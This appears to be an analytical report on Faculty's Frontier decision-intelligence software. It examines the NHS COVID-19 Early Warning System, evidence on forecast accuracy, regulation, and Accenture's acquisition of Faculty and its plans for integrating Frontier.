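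Capping recruitment at each site is a cruder option. *Selecting a randomization method for a multi-center clinical trial* calls this restricted recruitment, as opposed to competitive recruitment, where fast sites take as many patients as they can. *Modeling restricted enrollment and optimal cost-efficient design in multicenter clinical trials* (2022) covers the mathematics of these caps and of finding the cheapest design. In the original 50-site trial, a cap of 16 patients per site, twice the average, would delay the expected finish from 20 months to about 26 without guaranteeing any more patients over 75. A direct requirement on who takes part is usually better.

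Frontier could presumably include such a requirement as one of its policies. The goals on Faculty's clinical trials page are speed, cost, quality, probability of success and net present value (a measure of expected profit), so a sponsor that wants a representative trial would have to add that goal itself.

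## Mission-critical and safety-sensitive uses: the NHS system and what it shows

When Accenture announced in January 2026 that it would buy Faculty, it described Faculty, not Frontier, as known for applying AI "in mission-critical settings", where a failure could stop an organisation's essential work or endanger people. Its example, repeated when the purchase closed in March, was the Early Warning System that Faculty built for the NHS during the COVID-19 pandemic. About 1,000 people in the NHS were already using the system's forecasts a year before Faculty launched Frontier, so the system's record counts in Frontier's favour only to the extent that Frontier inherited something from it.

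### How the Early Warning System worked

Faculty's pandemic work began with collecting data. Warner (2023), Faculty's co-founder and chief executive, told the public inquiry into the pandemic that senior officials were relying on printed slides when the company started work on 3 March 2020. At one point the slides showed infections doubling every 6–7 days, while the data suggested 2–3 days. Over 12 days, 100 infections would grow to 400 if they doubled every six days, but to 1,600 if they doubled every three.

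Faculty, Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the health service's technology unit, NHSX, gathered and cleaned data from across the NHS. Much of this work involved settling definitions. Warner gave the example of a patient who enters intensive care at 11 pm, after the evening rounds, and could reasonably be counted under either that day or the next.

The forecasting system, which came later, predicted how many COVID-19 patients each hospital trust (an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals) would admit, and what type of bed they would need, up to three weeks ahead. The fullest public description is *COVID-19 Early Warning System* (2022), a case study Faculty wrote for the technology trade body techUK. The inputs included past admissions, positive tests, calls to the NHS's 111 advice line, and Apple and Google data on people's movements. The system updated its forecasts daily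 for 137 trusts, the regions and the whole country.

The method was *Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, in which each trust's forecast draws partly on data from other trusts. Suppose that a small trust admitted ten COVID-19 patients last week and ten this week, while admissions across its region rose by 50%. A forecast based only on the trust's own record would be ten for next week, and one based only on the regional trend would be 15. If growth at individual trusts typically differs from the regional rate by about 20%, a simple hierarchical model would forecast about 14, because ten patients are too few to show that the trust differs from the regional trend. A large trust that admitted 200 patients in both weeks would get a forecast of about 217, much closer to its own record. The Poisson-gamma model for clinical trials adjusts the recruitment rates of individual sites in a similar way.

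Faculty did not invent this approach, and other researchers published their versions in more detail. *Forecasting COVID-19 Counts At A Single Hospital* (Lee, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, 2021) presents hierarchical models of daily patient numbers and demonstrates them on eight hospitals in Massachusetts and ten in the UK. The researchers also forecast demand at three related hospitals in real time, two weeks ahead. Their models compared favourably with the hospitals' existing method, which was to scale down a statewide forecast.

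### How the NHS used the forecasts

The national team running the NHS's response, known as Gold Command, used the system to look for trouble one or two weeks ahead. Keith Willett, who directed the response, said this let the team talk to local leaders early about what they would need and for how long. According to Warner, the incident directors consulted it daily to decide when to move people between hospitals and where to send equipment such as ventilators. Individual trusts used it to judge how many routine operations they could safely schedule.

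In such decisions, the range around a forecast matters as much as the forecast itself. Suppose two hospitals each have 45 intensive care beds. One is forecast to need 40, with a likely range of 36 to 44, and the other is forecast to need 38, with a likely range of 25 to 55. The second hospital has the lower forecast but is more likely to run out of beds, so it has the stronger claim on spare ventilators.

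Faculty credits the system with helping supply managers to send ventilators and oxygen where they were needed "so no hospital has run out". It probably did help, but nobody can tell from this claim how many shortages it prevented, because managers also had local knowledge, other data and other forecasts. Warner himself called the system "one of many key pieces of information". In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Simon Stevens, who led NHS England at the start of the pandemic, said the government sometimes asked NHS England to plan for demand using models endorsed by SPI-M, a group of disease modellers who advised ministers. Some of the Early Warning System's predictions also went to that group. Another model, *EpiBeds*, gave the NHS weekly forecasts of admissions and occupied beds, though only for regions and nations.

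Faculty's figures for the scale of use are inconsistent. The techUK case study gives 500 forecasts a day, Faculty's *Forecasting hospital demand and capacity at the height of the pandemic* gives over half a million predictions in total, and Warner told the inquiry there were millions. These may all be true if some count a three-week forecast once and others count each of its 21 days. The user figures also differ. Faculty's own page gives over 1,000 daily users, while the techUK case study gives about 1,000 people who either opened the system or used its outputs.

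### How accurate was it?

Faculty gives only one accuracy figure on its page about the system. It says the system was "112%" better at predicting admissions than "a simpler model", but doesn't identify that model, the period or the measure of accuracy. An error can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure may mean that the simpler model's errors were 2.12 times as large as the Early Warning System's. On that reading, if the simpler model missed by 21 patients on average, the Early Warning System would have missed by about ten.

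There appears to be no technical paper on the system or independent evaluation of it. An evaluation was feasible, since *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* (Meakin, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods for English trusts with a baseline that assumed no change.

Simple methods could also do well. *Evaluation of a pragmatic approach to predicting COVID-19-positive hospital bed occupancy* (Lovett, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) used only techniques that an ordinary hospital analyst could use. It predicted occupied beds in north-west London with linear regression, based on recent positive tests and vaccinations. In stable periods, the average error was as low as about 10%, according to NIHR ARC Northwest London, a research partnership involved in the study. Occupied beds are easier to predict than admissions, because most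 of today's patients will still be in hospital tomorrow, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Faculty's.

Even a full evaluation would have to account for how the forecasts change admissions. If the system predicts 60 admissions and managers respond by diverting 20 patients to another hospital, only 40 arrive. The forecast was useful, but comparing it with actual admissions would show an error of 20. An evaluator would need a record of the diversions to correct for this.

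### Checking the intervals

Statisticians call the share of real outcomes that fall inside a model's intervals its *coverage*, which should be about 90% for 90% intervals. If only 70 of 100 outcomes fall inside, the intervals are too narrow, and hospitals that prepare for the top of the range will run short more often than they expect. Coverage also varies by chance, so 84 to 96 outcomes inside the intervals would be unremarkable for 100 unrelated forecasts.

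A forecaster can get high coverage by making every interval uselessly wide. An *interval score* prevents this by adding the width of the interval to a penalty for missing. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. If 65 patients arrive, three possible forecasts would score as follows:

| 90% interval | Width | Penalty | Score (lower is better) |
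|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 40 to 60 | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| 0 to 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Meakin and colleagues used interval scoring in their comparison. Faculty's system showed users how reliable its intervals had been and let them overlay past forecasts on the actual figures as they came in. Warner said this was meant to make users trust the model "neither too much nor too little". This was good design, and probably more useful to a bed manager than a single accuracy figure. But the public accounts don't include the coverage figures that users saw.

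Average coverage, like average accuracy, can be high even when the forecast intervals fail at the worst time. If they contain 92% of outcomes in 50 ordinary weeks but only 40% in the two weeks when a new wave arrives, coverage over the year is still 90%.

### When a new variant arrives

A new variant of a virus can change the patterns a model has learned. Suppose a region has 100 hospital admissions a week, growing by 25% a week. The model forecasts 195 a week in three weeks' time, with a 90% interval of 150 to 250. If a new variant then makes infections double every week, admissions would reach 800 a week over the same period. If the variant is also half as likely to put people in hospital, they would reach 400, still far above the interval.

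Forecasts for most trusts would be wrong in the same direction, which is especially bad for a national team. Gold Command could handle an unexpected surge at one hospital by moving ventilators from a quieter one, but there may be no quieter hospital when every forecast is too low.

A hierarchical model has an advantage here, because it uses data from the first trusts affected by the variant to adjust the forecasts for their neighbours. It still needs some of that data before it can adjust, and nobody can check a three-week forecast until three weeks have passed. Faculty (2021) said that its staff would help the NHS maintain and retrain the models as conditions changed. Another remedy is to use data that a variant or a change in testing is less likely to distort, such as measurements of the virus in sewage, which don't depend on who decides to take a test. Faculty built a model that fed these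 measurements into the Early Warning System, drawing on a programme that covered 40 million people. The programme paused shortly after Faculty had validated the model.

Published results for the weeks when the Alpha, Delta and Omicron variants took over would be the best evidence of how the system performed under sudden change. Warner said that it kept working effectively when other groups, including SPI-M, stopped forecasting. His account supports its reliability as a service but is little evidence of how large its forecast errors were at a turning point.

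### What passed from the NHS system to Frontier

People and experience passed from the NHS system to Frontier. In *A new frontier for decision-making* (2022), the Faculty post that launched the product, Warner wrote that the company had spent two years building its experience into Frontier, and mentioned the NHS's COVID-19 work as part of that experience. Andrew Brookes, Faculty's chief technology officer, helped build the Early Warning System and developed what Faculty calls the "backbone" of Frontier.

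There is no public evidence that code passed between the NHS Early Warning System and Frontier. Faculty delivered the NHS forecasts through the Faculty Platform, where data scientists build and run models. That platform predates Frontier. The methods also differ, since the Early Warning System forecast admissions statistically, while Frontier's twin simulates a whole workflow. A good forecast of arrivals could be an input to such a simulation, but a hospital would still have to test the rest of the simulation separately.

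Faculty's marketing makes the connection look closer than it is. *Frontier for the NHS*, its sales page for a hospital discharge tool, advertises the prize for best healthcare analytics project at the 2022 HSJ Partnership Awards. HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, gave that award for the Early Warning System, but a hospital manager reading the page could easily assume that Frontier had won it.

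The tool most clearly descended from the pandemic system forecasts admissions through accident and emergency, and was developed jointly by Faculty and NHS England. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* describes it as about twice as accurate as a baseline model, again without stating the measure. *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment* (Rosen and Spence, 2024) states that Faculty's contract ran from April 2021 to April 2023, and that NHS England has owned and maintained the tool alone since then. This is a good sign for other public bodies, because the NHS didn't remain dependent on its supplier. However, use has been modest. Government Transformation's *AI demand forecasting tool deployed across NHS emergency departments* reports about 170 active users a month in 50 organisations, although the tool is available to every trust in England.

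### Frontier's own record in hospitals

Frontier itself now runs in at least one American hospital system. TeleTracking, which sells software for managing hospital beds, has built it into a product called Decision IQ for Throughput. Harris (2025), in *Frontier at the Frontline*, explained that the product uses a computational twin of the hospital to forecast bottlenecks, simulate responses and recommend what staff should do first.

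The first results came from University of Louisville Health. *When the decision is the intervention* (Brookes, 2026) reports that within five months average length of stay fell by 22%, morning discharges rose by 20%, and the hospital processed 46% more emergency department admissions. Discharge processing became 15 minutes faster. TeleTracking and the hospital measured these changes against a site that wasn't using the system at the time, which makes them the best published evidence for Frontier in a safety-sensitive setting.

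They still don't isolate the effect of the software. The hospital also redesigned how its teams worked, and Brookes gives the redesign much of the credit. The 15 minutes can explain very little of the shorter stays, since 22% of a five-day stay is more than 26 hours. A change in the mix of patients could explain more. If a hospital has 100 patients who stay six days on average, and then also admits 46 emergency patients who stay two days each, the average stay falls by 21%, although nobody goes home sooner. A comparison site rules this out only if its mix of patients changed in the same way.

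Brookes's article does not report readmissions or deaths after discharge. Both should appear next to any reduction in length of stay to show whether the discharges were safe, because some patients who are sent home too early will come back.

### The contracts and the political links

Faculty's pandemic work drew criticism because of the company's connections to the government of the day. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had hired Faculty in 2016 to model data for Vote Leave, the pro-Brexit campaign. The Week's *Vote Leave’s AI firm handed government contracts worth £3m* repeated a Guardian report that Cummings's private consultancy had later paid Faculty almost £260,000, and that both sides declined to explain why. Ben Warner, Marc Warner's brother and a former Faculty data scientist, was an adviser in Downing Street. The Independent noted that two investors in Faculty,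 John Nash and Lord Agnew, were current or former Conservative ministers. Agnew later put his shares into a blind trust.

Critics of the procurement process complained that some contracts were awarded quickly and without competition. DIGIT, a technology news site, covered a £400,000 contract that had no rival bidders. The ministry responsible replied that it had an "urgent need" for analysts. Faculty's lawyers denied that the company had received preferential treatment.

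Warner answered that Faculty had won its NHS contract in open competition. The bidding took place in December 2019, before the pandemic, and the parties signed on 13 February 2020. He also said that his relationship with his brother was not a conflict of interest under civil service policy, and that he disclosed it informally when he started the work and formally on 1 April. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Cummings handed Faculty the NHS contract, but it only partly answers the question of competition. The companies that bid in 2019 were competing to be NHSX's AI partner. Faculty did the pandemic work as an addition to that contract, so no other company had a chance to bid for it. Faculty won the follow-on contract in 2021 after a new tender.

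A separate dispute concerned who would profit from the data. The news site openDemocracy and the legal campaign group Foxglove obtained the contracts for the NHS's COVID-19 data store after threatening to go to court. They found that the contracts had originally given Faculty and Palantir intellectual property rights and allowed them to train models on the data and profit from those models. Government lawyers said a later amendment had fixed this for Faculty, but did not release it at the time. The amendment's terms could affect how much of the NHS work Faculty could reuse in products such as Frontier.

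### Defence work

Faculty also works for the armed forces. The Guardian's *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (Jolly, 2025) reported that, according to Hadean, a British start-up and defence-industry partner, Faculty had experience of "developing and deploying AI models" on drones. Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* quoted Hadean as saying that the two companies were working on "subject identification" and on tracking moving objects. Critics were uneasy that a company doing this work also had NHS contracts and tested AI models for the government.

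Faculty has been unapologetic. Its defence lead, Andrew van der Lem, told Sifted, a publication about European start-ups, that many people had contacted the company after the Guardian's story and "treated it as an advert". He argued that Britain and Europe need control over their own defence technology.

Frontier is not known to be involved in the drone work. The Stack (2026) lists the Ministry of Defence among Faculty's clients, and Faculty's biography of Brookes credits him with "mission critical projects" for the ministry. The biography lists those projects separately from Frontier. Recognising objects from a drone is also very different from simulating a workflow. A military supply chain would be a more natural use for Frontier.

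### Testing "safe and ethical by design"

Faculty describes its AI as "safe and ethical by design". The obvious dangers of the systems discussed here are loss of privacy, bias and results that nobody can explain.

The NHS's emergency admissions tool gives the most detailed evidence on privacy. Rosen and Spence explain that the software takes patient records without names and uses only whether a patient was admitted, when, where and at what age. It combines these details into daily counts before forecasting, and hospital staff see only the counts. Some counts are very small. A user might see that five people in an age group were admitted to a trust on one day, which carries a slight risk that someone could identify them. NHS England kept the small numbers because hiding them would have made the forecasts less useful, and it judged the risk to be very low.

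These protections don't automatically extend to Frontier. Its discharge module for the Welsh health board Hywel Dda predicts how long a particular patient will stay, so it can't use daily totals in place of patient-level data. The client needs a new assessment of who can see each prediction and what they may do with it.

Privacy protection can also make bias harder to find. The NHS tool doesn't process ethnicity, so nobody can use its data to check whether the forecasts are worse for ethnic minority patients. Bias can enter through data that look neutral. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 infections, but one detects 500 of them and the other, which has fewer test centres, detects only 250. A model that relies on positive tests will forecast half as many patients in the second town, which may then receive too few ventilators. The Early Warning System also used each trust's past admissions,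 which would have corrected part of this error.

Faculty has a stronger case on explanations. Its NHS system showed how much each input, such as local tests or past admissions, contributed to a forecast. Warner pointed out that a rise caused by infections in the community calls for different action from one caused by infections inside a hospital. But the display shows what influenced the model, which may differ from what caused the rise. If a town opens a new test centre, recorded cases go up, and the display may show them raising the forecast although no more people are ill.

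### Evidence a buyer could ask for

A hospital or power company considering Frontier should ask first for back-tests on rare events. For a pandemic model, the tester would hide an entire wave from it, including the weeks when the wave began. A quiet period proves less than it seems to. If a system runs for 100 days without a serious error, it could still plausibly have a failure rate of 3% a day, or about 11 days a year. (Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.)

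The buyer also needs a safe fallback. Faculty ran the Early Warning System on both Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, so an outage at one company was less likely to stop it. Using two clouds doesn't help if a data feed fails and the system keeps using old figures. The software should detect stale data and warn users, and staff should practise working without it. The fallback matters more if recommendations take effect automatically. Faculty advertises that Frontier can put chosen strategies directly into operational systems. Gartner found that a person has to approve each action first, but a mistaken approval could still change many schedules at once. A hospital would need a quick way to stop the changes and restore the previous plan.

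Monitoring can give an early warning that the model is failing. With 137 trusts and accurate 90% intervals, admissions at about 14 trusts should fall outside their intervals on an ordinary day. If 50 do, the model has probably missed something that affects the whole country. The check works best on forecasts for the next few days, because three-week forecasts take too long to verify. The NHS's emergency admissions tool lets users compare any recent forecast with the real figures, but the check depends on someone doing so.

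That person should be named and have enough authority to act. NHS England's assessment of its tool identifies a product owner and the officials who approved it. Warner said in evidence to the inquiry that the government's first pandemic plan rested on assumptions nobody had examined thoroughly, and that no one seemed to feel empowered to question it. A manager who is responsible for an AI system but can't switch it off would similarly lack the authority to act on concerns about it.

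### Rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act sets the broadest requirements, and it covers British companies that sell AI systems in the EU. The Act lists the purposes that make a system high-risk, such as triaging emergency patients, dispatching ambulances or acting as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. The list would cover a version of Frontier that decided which emergency patients to see first, but it doesn't include forecasting a hospital's total admissions.

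Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, monitor performance after the sale, and design the systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for the listed purposes, until December 2027 at the latest, so a buyer should confirm which date is in force.

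The UK relies mainly on existing law. Organisations must assess the privacy impact before processing personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk, and people have safeguards when significant decisions about them are fully automated. Software for diagnosing or treating individual patients may count as a medical device. The NHS also has clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Both require a hazard log and a named clinical safety officer, who must be a clinician.

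A planning tool can fall outside the strictest of these rules and still do harm. NHS England's privacy assessment concludes that its forecasting tool poses no risk to individuals, because it doesn't influence decisions about any one patient's care. That is a fair conclusion about privacy, but a forecast that is 50 patients too low can leave an emergency department short of nurses. The rules cover even less in defence, because the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so a ministry that buys one has to write its own requirements for testing, fallback and human control into the contract.

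## What Accenture planned for Frontier and what it has done

When Accenture announced in January 2026 that it would buy Faculty, it said that Frontier "will join Accenture's suite of products". The announcement didn't name the suite, describe a technical design or give a timetable. Joining a suite could mean at least four things, and a company can do any of them without the others:

| What integration could mean | What would show that it has happened |
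|---|---|
| Accenture sells Frontier | New customers and licence income |
| Accenture installs Frontier for clients | Accenture consultants who can build a twin without Faculty's engineers |
| Engineers connect Frontier to Accenture's other software | A documented interface, with shared data and logins |
| Accenture absorbs the team that made Frontier | Faculty's staff and managers working within Accenture |

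### From partner to owner

Accenture and Faculty had been partners since December 2023, a little over two years before the purchase. As a partner, Accenture could sell and install Faculty's products without buying the company. Ownership lets Accenture keep all the licence income, decide what Faculty builds next, and prevent a rival consultancy from buying it. Accenture bought Faculty after seeing Frontier more closely than outsiders can, which is slight evidence that the product is good. But the deal included more than 400 AI specialists, and Accenture might have wanted them even if it thought little of the software.

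Accenture didn't disclose the price. Press estimates put it near $1 billion, or about $2.5 million for each of Faculty's employees. Accenture's spending figures allow a rough check. It invested $3 billion in the first nine months of its financial year, mainly in 13 acquisitions (*Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript*, 2026). Of that, it invested $1.6 billion in the second quarter, which ended in February, mainly in three acquisitions (*Second Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript*, 2026). That leaves about $1.4 billion for everything Accenture bought in the first and third quarters combined, including Faculty, whose sale closed in the third quarter.

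A price of $1 billion would fit, though it would use up most of that money. A much higher price would fit only if Accenture paid part of it in shares or after May. Accenture's annual report for fiscal 2026 came out in the autumn, but it may not show the price. Annual accounts often combine acquisitions that are small relative to the buyer, and even $1 billion is only about 1.3% of Accenture's annual revenue.

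When the purchase closed on 16 March, Accenture switched to the present tense in its release, writing that Frontier "joins" a suite of products that connect "data, AI models and business processes into a unified system". It still didn't name the other products. The new tense reflects the change of owner, since engineers could not have connected the systems that day.

### Why a consulting firm wants licence income

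Accenture measures its people's work in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time. It uses *non-FTE revenue* to mean income that doesn't depend on staff numbers, such as licences and subscriptions.

Suppose that each consulting client keeps one consultant busy for 1,500 hours a year at £120 an hour, and so pays £180,000. The consultant costs £120,000. A software client pays the same £180,000 for a licence, and ten developers maintain the software for every client, at a total cost of £1.2 million a year. (These figures are hypothetical.) The firm has the following left over:

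| Clients | Consulting | Licences | Licences, if each client also needs half an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £0.3m | –£0.3m | –£0.6m |
| 10 | £0.6m | £0.6m | £0 |
| 20 | £1.2m | £2.4m | £1.2m |
| 40 | £2.4m | £6.0m | £3.6m |

With few clients, the software loses money because the developers cost the same however many licences the firm sells. After the tenth client, it earns more than consulting, and each further licence adds £180,000, compared with £60,000 for a consulting client. If every client also needs half an engineer for set-up and support, the firm must have 20 clients before the software earns as much as consulting.

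Frontier probably falls between the two licence columns, because clients still need Faculty's engineers for part of the set-up. It also seems to have few customers. Accenture can help most with finding more, because it has more than 9,000 clients to sell to. It is less clear how Accenture would reduce the engineering each sale requires.

Ookla, a network data company that Accenture agreed to buy in March, shows how much revenue per employee licences can bring in. According to Accenture, Ookla made $231 million from subscriptions and licences in 2025 with 430 employees, or about $537,000 per employee. Accenture as a whole made about $91,000 per employee in fiscal 2026, based on the revenue and staff numbers it gives investors. Faculty has about as many employees as Ookla but earns much of its income from consulting, so its revenue per employee is probably lower.

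Accenture could also profit from software without selling licences. More than 60% of its work in fiscal 2025 was at a fixed price, and on that work it keeps any saving on labour until the client negotiates a lower fee. Suppose a client pays £900,000 a year for Accenture to plan its warehouses, and the job takes six planners at £120,000 each. If Frontier lets five planners do the same work, Accenture's margin rises from £180,000 to £300,000, before the cost of running the software, and none of the increase would appear as Frontier revenue. Accenture hasn't described using Frontier in this way, but it attributes the growth of fixed-price work partly to the rising importance of its own software platforms.

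Accenture also has reason to want this income because AI could reduce its existing revenue. Business Standard's *Accenture bets on AI, targets mid-single-digit growth for next two years* (2026) describes the industry's main worry as clients wanting more work for less money as AI automates it. A firm that bills for labour loses revenue when the same job takes fewer hours, unless it finds new work. Investors seem to have shared the worry, as the average price Accenture paid to buy back shares fell from about $246 between December and February to about $199 between March and May. Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, accepts that AI could affect the business "more than ever before" but expects new demand to exceed the work that disappears.

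### What Accenture has told investors

Three days after the purchase closed, Sweet told investors that Faculty would help Accenture expand into "areas of unmet AI demand, with non-FTE revenue". Later in the call, an analyst asked whether Accenture was moving towards buying companies for their intellectual property. Sweet said the company saw a growing opportunity to build or buy products where clients had no good solution, and gave Faculty's "really unique decision intelligence product" as an example.

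Sweet said, plausibly, that such gaps exist in companies' core operations, where needs are complex and specific to an industry. Less standard software is available for these operations than for many office tasks. Accenture listed insurance claims, manufacturing and identity checks at banks as examples. Planning a clinical trial or managing hospital beds would also fit. The phrase "really unique" is harder to defend, because Gartner rated many rivals alongside Faculty.

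Sweet gave no revenue, growth rate or customer count for Frontier, though she gave revenue, growth and staff numbers for Ookla in the same speech. In June, Accenture announced three acquisitions in cybersecurity for industrial equipment and reported that they had $208 million in annual recurring revenue, growing at 48%. The lack of similar figures for Frontier suggests that its revenue was small, though Accenture may have had other reasons to keep a new product's sales private.

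Even strong growth in Frontier's sales might not be visible in Accenture's results. Together, Ookla and the three cybersecurity companies bring in about 0.6% as much revenue as Accenture. If Frontier brought in $50 million a year, which would be a good result for a product with few known customers, it would account for less than 0.1% of Accenture's revenue.

Nobody mentioned Faculty or Frontier on the June call, the first after Accenture had owned Faculty for most of a quarter. Accenture did describe AI work for clients including BT, Cox Communications and the Brazilian bank Bradesco. When Sweet explained how Accenture would earn more non-FTE revenue, she cited the cybersecurity companies, as well as Ookla and Alfahealth, an Italian digital health platform. The cybersecurity deals alone raised Accenture's planned spending on acquisitions for the year from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

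This is weak evidence about how Frontier was doing, because large companies can take many months to choose software and Accenture had owned Faculty for only 11 weeks. It is better evidence of Accenture's priorities. By June, its main software investment was in cybersecurity, and it appears to have cost several times as much as Faculty.

Press reports of the autumn events don't mention Frontier either. *Accenture CEO* (Fairfield, 2026) covers the earnings call of 1 October, when Accenture's shares rose by more than 17%. Sweet said that AI was "now embedded across all of our work", and that more than 400 clients had started their first advanced AI projects with Accenture during the financial year. The article doesn't mention Faculty or Frontier, but it is short and would leave out most of the call.

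The Irish Times (2026), in *Will Dublin-headquartered Accenture survive or thrive in the age of AI?*, presented Accenture's Investor Day on 14 October as an attempt to calm nerves about the company's future. According to Business Standard, Accenture set a target of at least mid-single-digit growth for two years, and faster growth from fiscal 2029. Sweet gave three reasons for buying companies: to grow in markets where Accenture already works, to deepen its skills and to enter new markets. Faculty's consultants deepen its skills, and Frontier would be a way into a new market, although the article doesn't name Frontier.

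In March, Accenture called itself a "solutions and services company" with proprietary assets and platforms. By the autumn, it was telling investors that it delivers its expertise through consulting, managed services, its own platforms "and increasingly, software". Frontier fits this strategy well, but so do the larger businesses that Accenture bought or agreed to buy in the same year.

### Selling Frontier and installing it

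Accenture has unusual access to potential buyers. In June, it said that 195 of its 200 largest clients had been with it for more than ten years. A manager who has never heard of Faculty may try Frontier because a familiar Accenture consultant recommends it, and such recommendations could do more for adoption than any new feature.

Long relationships can also make software harder to sell. Sweet told analysts in June that clients are slow to change how they buy things they have always bought as services, and that new kinds of product are easier to sell without charging for staff. A drug company that already pays consultants to plan its trials may expect Frontier to come free with the advice. Accenture could then more easily charge for a new service, such as a simulation that stays in use after the consultants leave.

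There is little public evidence of sales through Accenture. Novartis, the one joint client that Accenture named at the closing, had already discussed its trials with Faculty, so Accenture probably did not introduce the two. TeleTracking built Frontier into its hospital software in 2025, before Accenture bought Faculty. A better sign of progress would be a named company that had no earlier relationship with Faculty and is paying for Frontier after a trial period.

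Medium-sized companies may be another new market for Frontier. In June Accenture announced Accenture Edge, a business for companies with annual revenue between $300 million and $3 billion. It said these companies want technology that is faster to deploy and easier to repeat. Frontier's templates could suit them, but Accenture didn't mention Frontier when it described the business. Companies of that size may also lack the clean event data that a twin needs, or the staff to maintain one.

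Installing Frontier takes more labour than selling it. Suppose that 100 of Faculty's employees can set it up, and that each installation occupies four of them for six months. They could complete 50 installations a year. If 5% of Accenture's 9,000 clients wanted Frontier, the work would take nine years. If Accenture trained another 1,000 people to do it, it would take about ten months. The number of Accenture consultants who can build and test a twin without help is therefore one of the most useful facts about the integration. In March, Accenture said that 192,000 employees had completed its course on the basics of AI agents, but it gave no such number for Frontier.

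Faculty's way of working fits Accenture's expanding use of *forward-deployed engineers*, who work alongside a client's staff to solve a problem that no existing product handles. When an analyst asked about them in March, Sweet said the model is most useful for unsolved problems in critical areas, where a team has to combine technical skill with detailed knowledge of the client. Accenture then tries to repeat the solution elsewhere. With Frontier, Faculty's engineers could build a twin for one warehouse and turn the common parts into a template for the next.

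Consultants may reuse too much. A newly trained consultant with a template and a deadline might not think to ask whether blocked aisles slow the pickers down in the next building, as an experienced engineer from Faculty might.

### Connecting Frontier to other software

There is no public design for connecting Frontier to Accenture's other products. Accenture's phrase "unified system" describes an aim. Frontier does have connectors to Databricks and Snowflake, which Accenture counts among its main newer partners in AI and data. But Faculty advertised these connectors before the purchase closed, and they don't depend on Accenture owning the company.

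For a connection between two programs to be useful, their data must mean the same thing in both. Suppose Accenture already runs invoicing for the warehouse, and its software marks an order as complete when the invoice goes out, while the twin treats an order as complete when the van leaves. If the warehouse ships 110 orders a day and sends the invoices a day later, a twin that relied on the invoicing records would count 110 shipped orders as still waiting and forecast an extra day's delay for every customer. The error would come from how engineers had joined the systems, even though each was working properly.

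The connection also has to preserve the privacy of clients that run Frontier in their own cloud accounts. If Accenture linked a twin to a system it hosts, some data might leave the client's account. A hospital or drug company would need to know which data moves, who can see it, and whether the link still works if the client drops one of the two products.

Close integration would benefit Accenture in ways that clients may not like. Accenture could advise a client on its decisions, supply the software that recommends them and run the operation that carries them out. This might work smoothly, but the client would find it harder to replace Accenture in any one of these roles, especially because it loses access to the simulation software when its Frontier contract ends. The client should keep its own copy of the data and the assumptions behind the twin, in a form that another supplier could use.

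### Palantir, OpenAI and two products called Frontier

Accenture planned to combine Frontier with custom-built systems and partners' products. Some partners have products that overlap with Frontier. In the same half-year, Accenture bought Decho and RANGR Data, which specialise in installing the software of Palantir, an American data company. Decho focuses on defence and the public sector in the UK, and RANGR Data works across industries in the United States. In February, Fortune reported that OpenAI had recruited Accenture, McKinsey, BCG and Capgemini to promote its agent platform, which is also called Frontier.

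The products have different main purposes:

| Product | Main purpose | What it could do about the warehouse promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty's Frontier | Simulates a workflow and compares decisions | Forecast the backlog and show that early overtime halves the total waiting |
| Palantir's Foundry | Joins data from many systems and supports applications built on it | Show orders, stock and shifts in one place, and send an approved rota to the staffing system |
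| OpenAI's Frontier | Lets companies build, run and manage AI agents | Run an agent that drafts the rota and asks an agency for more pickers |

A large company could use Palantir's software to supply clean data, Faculty's twin to test the options, and an OpenAI agent to do the paperwork. Faculty and Palantir have already worked together on the NHS's pandemic data.

Frontier and Palantir's Foundry also compete, mainly for budgets. Palantir's customers can build forecasts and what-if models inside Foundry, so a company that already pays for it will ask what a separate twin adds. Accenture now employs specialists whose job is to get the most out of Palantir's software. If a client needs a warehouse simulation, those specialists may build it in Foundry while a Faculty team proposes Frontier.

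Competition from OpenAI is less direct but may become more serious. The best language models did so well on Baek's stock-ordering problems that an agent on OpenAI's platform might handle a simple warehouse decision without a commercial twin. For more complicated decisions, an agent could use Faculty's twin through the programming interface, though the client would have to keep its own logs.

Accenture has strong reasons to sell its partners' software as well as its own. It told investors in March that bookings from its newer AI and data partners would more than double in fiscal 2026. Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir among them. Accenture earns fees for installing these partners' products, and on large projects the fees could easily exceed the price of a Frontier licence. But Accenture keeps all the licence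 income from Frontier and can benefit if a client comes to depend on the platform.

These incentives could bias a consultant's advice in either direction. A client should ask for a test of the same decision in the software it already owns, and for the full cost of each option over several years, including Accenture's fees. Because the products share a name, "Frontier" in a contract or sales presentation could mean a simulation or a platform for AI agents, so the client should check which company makes the product.

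### Faculty's people inside Accenture

Accenture has gone further in absorbing Faculty's team than in any other part of the integration. Faculty's employees joined when the purchase closed, and Marc Warner, their chief executive, also became Accenture's chief technology officer. Accenture described this as an expansion of his existing role and gave him a seat on its Global Management Committee. Sweet said Warner would help shape the company's technology strategy and attract talent.

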